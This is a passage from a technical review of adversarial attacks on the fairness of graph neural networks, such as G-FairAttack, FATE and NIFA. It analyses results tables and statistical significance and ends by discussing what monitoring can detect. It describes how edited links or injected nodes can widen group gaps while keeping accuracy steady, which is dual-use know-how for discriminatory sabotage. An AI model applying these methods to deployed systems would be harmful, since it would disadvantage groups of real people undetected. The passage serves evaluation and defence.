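| GraphSAGE | 14.00 | 15.14 | 13.14 | 14.67 | 15.33 |
| ΔDP penalty | 4.13 | 6.44 | 2.95 | 3.67 | 5.46 |
| FairGNN | 0.91 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 2.16 |
| EDITS | 8.94 | 11.57 | 9.07 | 12.29 | 11.61 |

G-FairAttack widened the plain GraphSAGE model's gap by 1.3 points, while accuracy rose by 0.2 and AUC fell by 0.15. By the estimate above, the wider gap corresponds to one or two people in the smaller group or about three in the larger. Random flips widened the gap almost as much for three of the victim models, and more for the model with a ΔDP penalty. The case for an optimized attack is therefore much weaker on GraphSAGE than on GCN. On the plain model, G-FairAttack's main advantage was that it changed accuracy and AUC less than random flips, which raised them by 0.75 and 0.54 points.

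GraphSAGE has separate parameters for a person's own attributes, which may explain both its higher accuracy and its smaller response to the attack. A GCN gives a person's own attributes very little weight compared with those of 50 or 100 friends. The attack also uses a simplified GCN as its surrogate, which predicts GraphSAGE's response less accurately than a GCN's.

In a second set of runs, Zhang and colleagues changed the objective of two attacks on accuracy, PRBCD and MinMax, to ΔDP and compared them with G-FairAttack. The budget was again 5 percent.

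| GraphSAGE victim | Clean | PRBCD | MinMax | G-FairAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.71 | 15.23 | 15.69 | 18.71 |
| ΔDP penalty | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.77 | 1.80 |
| FairGNN | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.53 | 4.40 |
| EDITS | 9.12 | 10.78 | 10.94 | 10.78 |

Both adapted attacks made the plain model fairer, while G-FairAttack widened the model's fairness gap by 2.0 points and lowered accuracy and AUC by about 0.2 each. G-FairAttack also left the plain model's training accuracy at 100 percent, whereas MinMax lowered it to 98.7 percent, misclassifying about seven of the 522 training accounts. Another method did slightly better than G-FairAttack only with EDITS. This comparison omits random flips, the closest competitor in the first set.

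The two sets also show how much the gap depends on training. Before any attack, the plain GraphSAGE model had a gap of 14.0 points in one set and 16.7 in the other, and the ΔDP-penalty model had 4.1 and 0.9. These differences between sets are larger than any change G-FairAttack made to either model's gap, so an operator who retrains regularly could easily mistake an attack of this size for ordinary variation.

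Optimized attacks on accuracy can also do worse than simple methods on GraphSAGE. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), a simple baseline, L1D-RND, caused more errors than the optimized attack PRBCD on GraphSAGE models trained on a large citation graph, at every budget from two to five. At a budget of five, the misclassification rate was 35 percent with L1D-RND and 28 percent with PRBCD. But another optimized attack, SGA, reached 71 percent, so GraphSAGE is not generally resistant to edited links. A search better suited to GraphSAGE might also widen its fairness gap further than G-FairAttack did.

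### The German credit graph, and whether the links are needed

Zhang and colleagues also attacked GraphSAGE models on the German credit graph. G-FairAttack raised the plain model's gap from 58.0 to 58.7 points, and gradient ascent raised it to 59.5. G-FairAttack also raised the gap from 2.9 to 4.6 points for the model trained with the ΔDP penalty and from 4.3 to 5.5 for FairGNN, with standard deviations of 2 to 3.5 points. G-FairAttack, gradient ascent and random flips each raised the gap for EDITS from 2.2 to 2.8 points.

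Changes this small are hard to interpret on this graph. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, trained the fairness-aware model NIFTY on it with three rules for when to stop training. Two of the rules gave the same accuracy, 69.2 percent, but ΔDP was 2.6 points with one and 8.2 with the other. The plain GraphSAGE victim was also weak. Its accuracy on the clean graph was 58.8 percent, while the GCN that Qian and colleagues trained reached about 71.5 percent.

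Qian and colleagues raise a more basic question about both credit graphs, which is whether a lender should use the links at all. The links come from similarities in the customers' own attributes, so they add little information. On their version of the Credit graph, a plain neural network that ignored the links did better than a GCN on every measure:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
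| Plain network | 76.9 | 71.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| GCN | 73.6 | 67.6 | 11.5 | 9.6 |

The plain network's gaps varied a lot between runs, but editing links cannot change its predictions. On the German graph, the plain network matched the GCN's accuracy with a ΔDP of 7.3 points, compared with the GCN's 36.7. A lender with data like these could avoid the attack by dropping the GNN, with little or no loss of accuracy. On Pokec-z, where the links are real friendships, the GCN was about four points more accurate, so an operator would lose some accuracy by dropping it.

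## Experiments on trained graph attention networks

G-FairAttack chooses its edits using a surrogate model that gives every neighbour equal weight, while a GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the edits still work on GATs, using the Facebook accounts, a budget of 5 percent and three random seeds. ΔDP rose for all four GAT victim models, but by at most 1.5 points, and the results varied so much between seeds that chance could explain a rise of that size.

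### The plain GAT

The table shows how one trained GAT design responded to each attack, with the average and standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Attack | Accuracy | AUC | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.93 ± 1.39 | 66.97 ± 2.36 | 2.84 ± 1.34 | 0.71 ± 0.44 |
| Random flips | 79.30 ± 0.55 | 67.33 ± 0.50 | 1.11 ± 0.47 | 0.51 ± 0.48 |
| FA-GNN | 80.15 ± 0.48 | 67.45 ± 2.45 | 4.62 ± 1.60 | 0.26 ± 0.44 |
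| Gradient ascent | 80.25 ± 1.40 | 67.30 ± 2.16 | 4.24 ± 1.16 | 1.35 ± 1.00 |
| G-FairAttack | 79.09 ± 1.21 | 66.76 ± 2.50 | 4.35 ± 1.66 | 1.73 ± 1.67 |

G-FairAttack raised ΔDP by 1.5 points and ΔEO by 1.0, while accuracy fell by 0.8 and AUC by 0.2. FA-GNN's random DD links raised ΔDP slightly more, and gradient ascent raised it slightly less. The three methods choose links in very different ways, but their ΔDP results are within 0.4 points of each other, so G-FairAttack's more elaborate search brought no benefit on this measure. G-FairAttack did better on ΔEO, which FA-GNN lowered.

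Random flips narrowed the parity gap by 1.7 points. Most pairs of accounts have no link, so flipping random pairs mostly adds links, and these may have made the two groups' neighbourhoods more alike. The effect on GAT therefore seems to depend on which links are flipped, even if the method used to choose them does not matter.

### How much three runs can show

The poisoning results suggest that the test set has 100 people in one group and 214 in the other. If so, a rise of 1.5 points in ΔDP corresponds to changed predictions for only one or two people in the smaller group, or about three in the larger.

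ΔEO is based on even smaller counts. In the GraphSAGE experiments, it was sometimes identical in all three runs, with values such as 1.35, 2.70 and 6.76 points. These equal 1/74, 2/74 and 5/74, which suggests that the smaller group has 74 truly positive accounts. Another value, 2.32, fits 3/74 − 3/173, which suggests that the larger group has 173. The two counts add up to 247, the number of accounts that a constant prediction gets right. If these counts are right, changing the prediction for one person in the smaller group changes ΔEO by 1.35 points, more than the attack's average effect on the plain GAT.

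The GAT's accuracy was also close to the 78.66 percent of a constant prediction. It classified 251 of the 314 accounts correctly on the clean graph, only four more than a constant prediction would, and an average of 248.3 after G-FairAttack. An operator would see accuracy fall by less than a point, but the attack removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over giving every account the same label.

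A simple significance test compares the rise in ΔDP with the spread between runs:

$$t = \frac{4.35 - 2.84}{\sqrt{(1.34^2 + 1.66^2)/3}} \approx 1.2$$

With three runs in each condition, $t$ must be at least about 2.8 to reach the usual 5 percent level. The difference between G-FairAttack and random flips is larger, at 3.2 points, and gives a $t$ of about 3.3. Its significance depends on whether the test assumes equal spread in both conditions.

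This test treats the clean and attacked results as if they came from different models. A test on the change in each model's gap would suit an evasion experiment better, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the individual changes. Given the published figures, the standard deviation of these changes could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.0 points, and the result would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.6. That would require a correlation of at least 0.94 between the models' gaps before and after the attack.

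More seeds would help because GAT training on this graph is unstable. The plain GAT's AUC had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, compared with 0.05 for the plain GCN. Training settings matter even more. In the poisoning experiments, a separately trained GAT had an accuracy of 69.2 percent and a ΔDP of 8.1 points before any attack. If the true effect is 1.5 points and the spread stays the same, an unpaired comparison would need about 17 models in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

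The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. In the main Facebook experiments, G-FairAttack raised ΔDP for all 12 victim models (four each with GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT), while random flips raised it for only six. But the 12 results are not independent, since they share the same test accounts and probably many of the same edits.

### Fairness-aware GATs

G-FairAttack had these effects when GAT replaced GCN in the three fairness-aware designs:

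| Victim | Accuracy | AUC | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔDP penalty | 80.15 → 78.77 | 66.50 → 66.74 | 4.88 → 5.48 | 0.52 → 1.09 |
| FairGNN | 79.19 → 78.45 | 66.17 → 63.94 | 2.47 → 3.69 | 0.64 → 2.13 |
| EDITS | 79.30 → 76.01 | 68.59 → 63.08 | 0.66 → 1.04 | 3.27 → 4.74 |

Two of these designs did little to improve fairness even on the clean graph. The model with a ΔDP penalty had a larger parity gap than the plain GAT, and FairGNN's gap was only 0.4 points smaller than the plain GAT's. The standard deviation of FairGNN's gap was 2.9 points, which is larger than the gap.

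None of the three increases in ΔDP has a $t$ value above 0.8 in an unpaired test. FairGNN's ΔEO rises more clearly, with a $t$ of about 3.1, but this is the largest $t$ value in eight comparisons across the four victim models, so the rise is more likely to be due to chance than that value alone suggests.

The other attacks had these effects on ΔDP, with accuracy in brackets:

| Victim | Random flips | FA-GNN | Gradient ascent |
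|---|---|---|---|
| ΔDP penalty | 2.82 (79.83) | 5.64 (80.15) | 5.19 (80.36) |
| FairGNN | 1.49 (79.62) | 1.84 (79.19) | 2.73 (78.98) |
| EDITS | 0.81 (76.01) | 0.66 (79.30) | 0.81 (77.50) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that G-FairAttack remains the most effective attack on fairness-aware models when the architecture changes. Measured by ΔDP on GAT, it was the most effective against FairGNN and EDITS, but FA-GNN did slightly better against the model with a penalty.

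G-FairAttack left each of the four GAT victims with the lowest accuracy of any attack (tied with random flips on EDITS), even though it is the only one of these methods that limits the change in prediction loss. FA-GNN did not lower the accuracy of any victim. G-FairAttack's limit probably did not prevent the lower accuracy because the method measures loss on its surrogate, and a flip that leaves the surrogate's loss unchanged can still change a GAT's. The fall in accuracy for the model with a ΔDP penalty, from 80.15 to 78.77 percent, has a $t$ value of 4.6, so it is better established than any of the increases in the fairness gaps.

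With EDITS, the attack would be easy to notice. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points, or about ten accounts, to well below the constant baseline, and AUC fell by 5.5 points, while ΔDP rose by only 0.4 points. Random flips produced the same average accuracy, AUC and ΔEO, so the damage probably came from how EDITS reprocessed the edited graph and had little to do with the choice of links.

### From equal weights to learned weights

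Suppose a person's neighbourhood in a GAT has $k$ entries with equal raw attention scores, and a new neighbour's raw score is higher by $\delta$. The new neighbour's weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{\delta}}{k + e^{\delta}}$$

For a Facebook account with 100 entries, the added neighbour's attention weight is 1.0 percent if $\delta$ is 0, the same as in the surrogate, but 6.9 percent if $\delta$ is 2 and 0.14 percent if $\delta$ is −2. Two edits that look equally useful on the surrogate can therefore differ 50-fold in their effect on a GAT. Removing a link has the same problem, because cutting off a neighbour who gets almost no attention changes almost nothing.

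Attention weights are always positive, so attention in a single layer does not change the direction of a new neighbour's effect. That direction can differ from the surrogate's prediction, because the GAT has different parameters and may assign the neighbour a different value. For example, a person whom the surrogate scores low could raise the GAT's average.

A second layer adds an effect that the surrogate lacks. Raw attention scores in the first layer depend only on people's attributes, so a new link does not change them. Scores in the second layer depend on the first layer's output vectors, which the new link changes for the two people it connects. The attention weights from their neighbours to them may then rise or fall, so a single flip can alter the weights of links that the attacker never touched.

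The search also favours people close to the surrogate's decision threshold. If different people are close to the GAT's threshold, many of the edits target predictions that won't change. These differences could explain why G-FairAttack raised ΔDP by only 0.4 to 1.5 points on GAT victims, compared with 1.2 to 5.3 points on GCN victims with the same accounts. The experiments do not isolate the effect of any one difference, and the spread between seeds is large enough to explain part of the gap.

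Zhang and colleagues note that their method also works in a white-box setting if the victim model, here the GAT, replaces the surrogate. They do not test this, and it would be much slower because their shortcut for updating scores relies on a linear surrogate. On Facebook, the search shortlists 10 percent of all node pairs, or about 54,500 candidates. Evaluating each candidate for each of the 2,675 flips would require roughly 146 million evaluations of the GAT, though a smaller shortlist would require fewer.

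### White-box attacks on the accuracy of GAT and GATv2

Studies of attacks on accuracy provide evidence of what an attacker can do with full access to an attention model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) ran evasion attacks on GCN, GAT, GATv2 and several graph transformers. A graph transformer lets every node attend to every other node, and usually receives information about the links through extra inputs that describe each node's position in the graph.

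Brody, Alon and Yahav revised GAT in 2022 as GATv2. In GAT, the raw score is an increasing function of the sum of two numbers, one for the person and one for the neighbour. Each attention calculation therefore ranks possible neighbours in the same order for every person. An attacker who can see the model could look for accounts near the top of that ranking and link them to many targets. GATv2 applies the nonlinear step before combining the numbers into a score, so the ranking can differ from person to person.

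Foth and colleagues searched for edits with PRBCD, the gradient attack that Zhang and colleagues adapted to fairness. To get gradients through attention, they gave each link a probability $p$ of existing and added $\log p$ to its raw attention score. This leaves the score unchanged at $p = 1$, and the neighbour's attention weight goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0.

The gradient still overestimates the effect of adding a link. Let $m$ be a person's current average, $v$ the new neighbour's value, $E$ the exponential of the new raw score, and $S$ the sum of the exponentials for the existing entries. The gradient at $p = 0$ predicts that the average will change by $E(v-m)/S$, but adding the full link changes it by only $E(v-m)/(S+E)$. With 100 existing entries whose raw scores are 0 and a new score of 2, the prediction is 7 percent too large. With four such entries, it is almost three times the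 actual change. The attack partly corrects for such errors at the end, when it draws 20 sets of whole edits and keeps the one that does the most damage.

The GAT and GATv2 tests used CLUSTER, a collection of artificial graphs with about 117 nodes each. Every graph has six clusters with one labelled node apiece, and the model has to assign the other nodes to clusters. At budgets of up to 5 percent, the transformers were consistently more robust than GCN, GAT and GATv2, though they were also more accurate to begin with. Even the transformers lost a great deal of accuracy at a budget of 1 percent, which is about 20 edits per graph:

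| Transformer | Clean accuracy | Attacked | Attacked, links of labelled nodes protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 53.9% | 62.9% |

So learned weights did not make GAT or GATv2 safe from edited links. But CLUSTER is unusually fragile because a model relies on one labelled node per cluster, and most of the edits involved those nodes. The Facebook task has no such weak point. Foth and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results show that edits can change many predictions, but not whether an attacker could concentrate those changes in one group while keeping accuracy steady.

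Foth and colleagues' transfer tests are more directly relevant to G-FairAttack's choice of surrogate. On a fake-news task, where the attacker adds users to the tree of retweets around an article, the best edits transferred from another transformer did more damage to a transformer than edits transferred from a GCN. Foth and colleagues suggest that the transformers may be more alike. The comparison somewhat favours the transformer attacks, because it compares the best of several with a single GCN attack. On CLUSTER, edits from a GCN transferred well. An attacker who expects the target to be a GAT might therefore do better with an attention-based surrogate, but the benefit would depend on the task.

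As of December 2026, there appear to be no later published tests of fairness evasion attacks on GAT, and none on graph transformers. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) describes FairGT as a fair transformer designed because fairness methods built for message passing do not carry over to transformers. *FairPGT* (2026), another fair transformer, aims to keep attention neutral between groups while sorting nodes into clusters, and was tested on graphs including Credit and German. It is unknown how well that neutrality would hold if links were edited.

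## Attacks on the training graph and attempts to reproduce results

None of the attacks on a trained plain GAT raised its parity gap (ΔDP) by more than 1.8 points. When Zhang and colleagues edited the same Facebook graph before training, one attack raised a plain GAT's ΔDP from 8.1 to 74.6 points while accuracy stayed near 69 percent. Such poisoning can do far more damage than any published evasion attack on fairness, but mostly through a method unavailable to someone attacking a deployed model.

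### What retraining changes

Edits made before training change the model's parameters, and new parameters change everyone's score, not only the scores of people near an edited link.

Suppose a model's raw score for a person is $u + wm$, where $u$ summarizes attributes unrelated to group, $w$ is a trained parameter, and $m$ is a neighbourhood average that is about +1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1. If training on the clean graph gives $w = 0.1$, a person with $u = 0.5$ scores 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, and both get a positive prediction. An attacker then edits links among the training nodes so that $m$ appears to predict the label, and retraining raises $w$ to 0.8. The scores become 1.3 and −0.3, so everyone in group 1 with $u = 0.5$ gets a negative prediction, including people far from any edited link. With $w$ fixed at 0.1, the attacker would have to push $m$ below −5 for each of these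 people, which is impossible because $m$ is an average of values near ±1.

Retraining also fits the model to the training labels again, which tends to recover accuracy lost to the edits. The operator's retraining therefore helps hide the attack, whereas a fixed model gets no such correction. Sometimes retraining on the edited graph produces a better model. After Zhang and colleagues added FA-GNN's DD links to the Facebook graph, a retrained plain GAT reached 80.7 percent accuracy, up from 69.2, and its ΔDP fell from 8.1 to 3.0 points.

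### The same attack with and without retraining

In its poisoning form, G-FairAttack retrains the surrogate after every flip and tests the next candidates on the new parameters. The victim model then trains on the finished graph. This table compares the change in ΔDP, in points, for fixed and retrained GCN victims:

| Victim | Facebook, fixed | Facebook, retrained | Pokec, fixed | Pokec, retrained | Credit, fixed | Credit, retrained |
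|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | +2.8 | +8.7 | −2.1 | −2.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ΔDP penalty | +3.8 | +11.0 | +3.6 | +6.2 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| FairGNN | +1.2 | +7.9 | +1.3 | +3.1 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| EDITS | +5.3 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoning fails more easily but does more damage when it works. On Facebook, the damage was much greater for three of the four victim models, but their accuracy also fell by 1.7 to 2.5 points, to just below the 78.7 percent that a constant prediction would reach. Retraining made little difference on Credit.

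Zhang and colleagues used different training settings in the two sets of experiments, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of retraining. On Pokec, for instance, they set the weight of the ΔDP penalty to 150 for the fixed models and 80 for the retrained ones, and the clean GCN's accuracy was 67.1 percent in one set and 61.5 percent in the other. A better test would measure a trained model's fairness gap on an edited graph, retrain the model on that graph with the same settings, and measure the gap again.

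With GraphSAGE on Facebook, poisoning raised ΔDP by 2.1 to 2.5 points for three of the victim models, compared with about 1.3 under evasion. With EDITS, ΔDP rose from 4.6 to 17.6 points, but flipping links at random raised it to 16.7, so the choice of links hardly mattered.

### A gap of 75 points in a retrained GAT

The attack behind the largest number was Metattack, which researchers designed to reduce accuracy. It estimates how changing each link would affect the attacker's objective after the model has trained on the changed graph. Zhang and colleagues replaced its objective with ΔDP and used a GCN without a fairness term as the surrogate. A plain GAT gave these results after training on each version of the Facebook graph:

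| Training graph | Accuracy | AUC | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2 | 60.0 | 8.1 ± 3.2 | 4.3 ± 4.1 |
| Random flips | 71.8 | 57.2 | 3.8 ± 3.4 | 4.2 ± 4.4 |
| FA-GNN | 80.7 | 73.6 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 2.3 |
| Metattack | 69.1 | 63.3 | 74.6 ± 3.8 | 70.3 ± 2.6 |
| G-FairAttack | 73.4 | 57.4 | 9.9 ± 1.6 | 5.3 ± 3.2 |

A rise of 66 points is far larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy stayed the same and AUC went up, so an operator monitoring only those two metrics would have seen no sign of a problem.

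The clean model was already poor, misclassifying about 97 of the 314 test accounts, 30 more than a constant prediction would. The earlier estimate put 100 test accounts in the smaller group, 74 of them truly positive, and 214 in the larger group, 173 of them truly positive. With those counts, a gap of 74.6 points requires at least 68 errors, nearly all of them missed positives in the smaller group. No model with accuracy above about 78 percent could have such a gap, but this GAT already made enough errors that Metattack could produce it by changing which accounts were misclassified. A gap of that size in favour of the smaller group would take about 145 errors, so the attack must have disadvantaged the smaller group.

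GraphSAGE was more accurate, which limited how large the demographic parity gap (ΔDP) could become. It made about 26 errors on the same accounts, enough for a gap of up to 33 points, and Metattack raised the gap only from 16.8 to 19.2 points. Plain GCNs were more vulnerable. Their gaps rose from 6.3 to 33.3 points on Facebook and from 8.4 to 44.9 on Pokec, while accuracy fell by 1.0 and 1.4 points.

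Metattack was also much weaker against fairness-aware GATs. It raised the gap from 2.2 to 8.6 points for the model with a ΔDP penalty, and narrowed it for FairGNN and EDITS. G-FairAttack produced larger gaps than Metattack for all three models, at 11.0 points with the ΔDP penalty, 3.2 for FairGNN and 7.0 for EDITS. This is consistent with G-FairAttack's surrogate having a fairness term, which Metattack's lacks.

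### FATE

Kang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning*, present a poisoning method called FATE. The attacker looks for the graph $\tilde G$ that will produce the most biased model once someone trains on it:

$$\max_{\tilde G}\; b\big(\Theta^*(\tilde G)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta^*(\tilde G) = \arg\min_{\Theta}\, \ell(\tilde G, \Theta), \qquad d(G, \tilde G) \le B$$

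The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\Theta^*$ with the lowest prediction loss $\ell$ on the edited graph. The outer problem is to choose edits, within a budget $B$, that maximize a bias measure $b$. The surrogate is a two-layer linear GCN, as in G-FairAttack.

In each round, the attacker first trains the surrogate for 500 passes over the data, then computes a meta-gradient, which describes how a small change in each link would affect the trained model's bias. Calculating this exactly would require tracing every training step, so FATE approximates it by multiplying the effect of the final parameters on bias by the effect of the graph on those parameters. It then flips the links with the largest predicted rise in bias. Most of the experiments used three rounds, with one flip in the first and the rest of the budget split equally between the other two. Each of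 the last two rounds therefore makes about half the flips using a single gradient, whereas G-FairAttack retrains its surrogate after every flip.

FATE works with any bias measure that has a gradient, and Kang and colleagues tested two. For statistical parity, they replaced the count of positive predictions with a smooth estimate. Individual fairness ignores groups and requires similar people to get similar outputs. Its bias measure is

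$$\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\|Y_i - Y_j\|^2$$

where $Y_i$ is the model's output for person $i$ and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of two people's lists of links.

Unlike G-FairAttack, FATE has no explicit limit on the change in loss. Kang and colleagues call FATE deceptive because its inner problem minimizes prediction loss, but any operator who trains a model does the same.

The victims trained on each edited graph with five random seeds. The table gives ΔDP for two small Pokec samples and for Bail, a graph of 18,876 criminal defendants with race as the sensitive attribute:

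| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, 5% budget | GCN, 25% budget | GAT, clean | GAT, 5% budget | GAT, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 7.1 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Pokec-z | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Bail | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

GCN's accuracy rose slightly on the Pokec samples and fell by up to one point on Bail, while GAT's changed by less than a point. The edits transferred from the GCN surrogate to GAT, but the evidence for this is uneven. On Pokec-z, the rise in GAT's unfairness at a 5 percent budget has a $t$ value of about 2.5 in an unpaired test, just above the usual threshold of 2.3. On Pokec-n, the rise was 2.4 points with standard deviations of 3.2 and 5.1, so it could easily be chance.

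Kang and colleagues also attacked FairGNN and concluded that it is vulnerable. Its ΔDP on Pokec-z rose from 7.0 to 8.0 points at a 5 percent budget. However, on the clean graphs, the FairGNN models were no fairer than the plain GCNs in two of three cases and only 0.4 points fairer in the third, so the experiment hardly tested a model with a small fairness gap.

The attack on individual fairness was weaker. On Pokec-n, FATE's flips raised a GCN's bias from 0.9 to 1.2 at a 5 percent budget, while random links raised it to 1.6. With GAT, no increase exceeded the standard deviation between runs.

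The adapted Metattack is very similar to FATE, but on what appears to be the same sample of 7,659 Pokec users, it raised a GCN's gap by 36.5 points, while FATE raised it by 0.1. Both attacks had a nominal budget of 5 percent. Possible reasons for the difference are that Metattack recomputes its gradient after each flip and that the studies used different shares of the users as training nodes, 13 percent in one and 50 percent in the other.

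The budgets may differ too. Kang and colleagues count 20,550 friendships in this sample, and Zhang and colleagues count 41,100, exactly twice as many. The larger figure probably counts every friendship twice, as happens with the Facebook graph, which would double the real budget. But FATE reached only 7.5 points with a 10 percent budget, so the budget alone cannot explain the difference.

### NIFA

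Luo and colleagues designed NIFA for attackers who can create new accounts but cannot edit links between existing ones. This is more realistic on the many social networks where a new account can follow strangers than in a co-author network, where a fake scientist would need publications with real scientists.

NIFA first chooses which real people to link to. It trains a GCN and runs it many times, each time with a random part of the parameters switched off. It then targets the people in each group whose predictions vary most, because they are probably close to the decision threshold.

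Next, the attack assigns half of the new nodes to each group and links each one to random targets in that group only. Luo and colleagues justify this rule by homophily, the share of a person's neighbours who belong to the same group. If 6 of a person's 10 neighbours share their group, one new node raises the share from 60 to 64 percent. With greater homophily, the average over a person's neighbours carries more information about the person's group. On Pokec-z, however, nearly all friendships are already within one region, and for someone with 19 such neighbours out of 20, a new node would raise the share only from 95.0 to 95.2 percent. The rule may instead matter there because each new node's attributes directly influence only one group. When Luo and colleagues let new nodes link to both groups, the attack became clearly weaker.

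The last step sets the new nodes' attributes by minimizing

$$L = L_{CE} + \alpha L_{CF} + \beta\,(L_{SP} + L_{EO})$$

$L_{CE}$ is the surrogate's prediction loss, which discourages damage to accuracy. The other terms are negative squared distances, so minimizing them increases the distances. $L_{CF}$ separates the average attributes of the two sets of new nodes, $L_{SP}$ separates the average outputs of the two groups, and $L_{EO}$ separates those outputs among people who share a true label. NIFA alternates between training the surrogate and updating the new nodes' attributes, which it keeps within the range of real ones so that they don't stand out.

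The budget is 1 percent of the *labelled* nodes, which is much less than 1 percent of the graph. It comes to about 103 new accounts among the 67,796 users of the full Pokec-z sample, 88 in Pokec-n, and 32 in DBLP, the co-author network that Hussain and colleagues also used. All victims trained on the enlarged graph. The table shows ΔDP before and after the attack:

| Victim | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | DBLP | Change in accuracy on DBLP |
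|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 7.1 → 17.4 | 0.9 → 10.1 | 3.8 → 13.5 | −2.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.3 → 6.2 | 1.7 → 3.3 | 4.3 → 10.2 | −2.7 |
| FairGNN | 1.9 → 5.7 | 1.4 → 6.1 | 2.0 → 5.9 | −0.6 |
| FairVGNN | 3.8 → 11.0 | 1.9 → 3.5 | 1.9 → 8.0 | −3.6 |
| FairSIN | 1.7 → 9.5 | 0.4 → 11.8 | 0.2 → 10.9 | −2.3 |

ΔDP also rose on every graph for two other victim models, APPNP and SGC, both variants of graph convolution. Accuracy on the Pokec samples fell by at most two points. On DBLP, APPNP's error rate more than doubled, from 3.4 to 7.5 percent, although Luo and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as slight everywhere. As in the experiments on fixed models, GraphSAGE changed less than GCN. GAT was not among the victim models.

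New nodes could also affect an already trained model, since message passing would carry their attributes to the people they link to. Luo and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of NIFA's effect depends on retraining.

### Which results have held up

Luo and colleagues also ran earlier attacks, giving each the same number of new nodes or changed links as NIFA. On the two Pokec samples, FATE ran out of memory and G-FairAttack did not finish within three days, so DBLP is the only graph where all the fairness attacks can be compared:

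| Attack on a GCN, DBLP | Accuracy | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 3.8 |
| FA-GNN | 95.5 | 3.3 |
| FATE | 94.9 | 3.6 |
| G-FairAttack | 95.1 | 6.8 |
| NIFA | 93.4 | 13.5 |

NIFA produced by far the largest fairness gap, but it also reduced accuracy the most. The comparison also favours NIFA because it could design the attributes of the nodes it added, while the other methods only changed links. Figge and colleagues repeated the NIFA experiments in 2025 and found only partial support for the claim that NIFA outperforms other attacks.

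Outside researchers have tested FA-GNN the most. On the small Pokec-z sample, Kang and colleagues found that its DD links lowered a retrained GCN's gap from 6.6 to 2.2 points at a 5 percent budget, then raised it to 13.5 at 10 percent and 25.4 at 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop at their 5 percent budget, from 8.4 to 2.5 points. A gap that shrinks and then grows is consistent with the links pushing the signed gap through zero. This supports the suggestion that FA-GNN narrowed the *trained* GCN's gap on Pokec because the clean model favoured the region that the links hurt.

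Results can also differ within one paper. In Zhang and colleagues' main poisoning experiment on Credit, G-FairAttack raised the gap with EDITS from 7.2 to 8.1 points. In a separate poisoning experiment on the same graph, which compared surrogates, it raised the gap from 6.4 to 11.3. The gap reached 10.5 points with a surrogate that had no fairness term and 10.8 with one that had a ΔDP penalty. The differences among the surrogates are smaller than the standard deviations, and much smaller than the difference between the two experiments.

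*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, from May 2026, is the largest re-evaluation of attacks on graphs, with more than 453,000 experiments. It finds that a simple baseline can beat PRBCD on GraphSAGE, which is a reason to be cautious about rankings from an attack's own designers. The experiments concern accuracy, so they cannot confirm or refute claims about fairness gaps.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of a fairness evasion result. The closest is Luo and colleagues' test of G-FairAttack on DBLP, but they retrained the victim model. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so another team could attempt a reproduction.

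## What accuracy monitoring misses and what other checks can detect

An alarm on accuracy or AUC would have missed most of the evasion attacks described so far. Measuring the fairness gap itself works better in principle, but detecting a small change requires data on thousands of people. The most sensitive checks compare the current links with those in a trusted earlier copy of the graph, or compare the predictions that the two versions produce.

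### What an operator can observe

Scores and predicted labels are available as soon as a model runs, but true labels come later or never. A card issuer learns whether a customer defaults only when the payment is due, and a social network may never learn a user's real working field. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before predictions reach users from monitoring afterwards, when true labels may arrive. In the first stage, accuracy, AUC and equal opportunity are very hard and often impossible to calculate.

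Some labels are never observed because of the prediction itself. If a bank lends only to people with a positive prediction, it learns which of them fail to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the model approves 380 people both before and after the attack, and 320 of them repay each time. The ten people in group 1 who wrongly lose their approval do not appear in the repayment records.

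Data on group membership may also be missing. In *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) interpret EU data protection law as requiring model owners to remove sensitive attributes before training. They add that links can still reveal these attributes, because people who share them tend to be connected.

The checks therefore differ in what data they need:

| Check | True labels | Group membership | Earlier record of the links |
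|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and AUC | yes | no | no |
| ΔDP | no | yes | no |
| ΔEO | yes | yes | no |
| Scoring the same people on old links | no | only to find out which group lost | yes |
| Audit of link counts | no | no | yes |
| Audit of link types | for types defined by label | for types defined by group | yes |

### Alarms on accuracy and AUC

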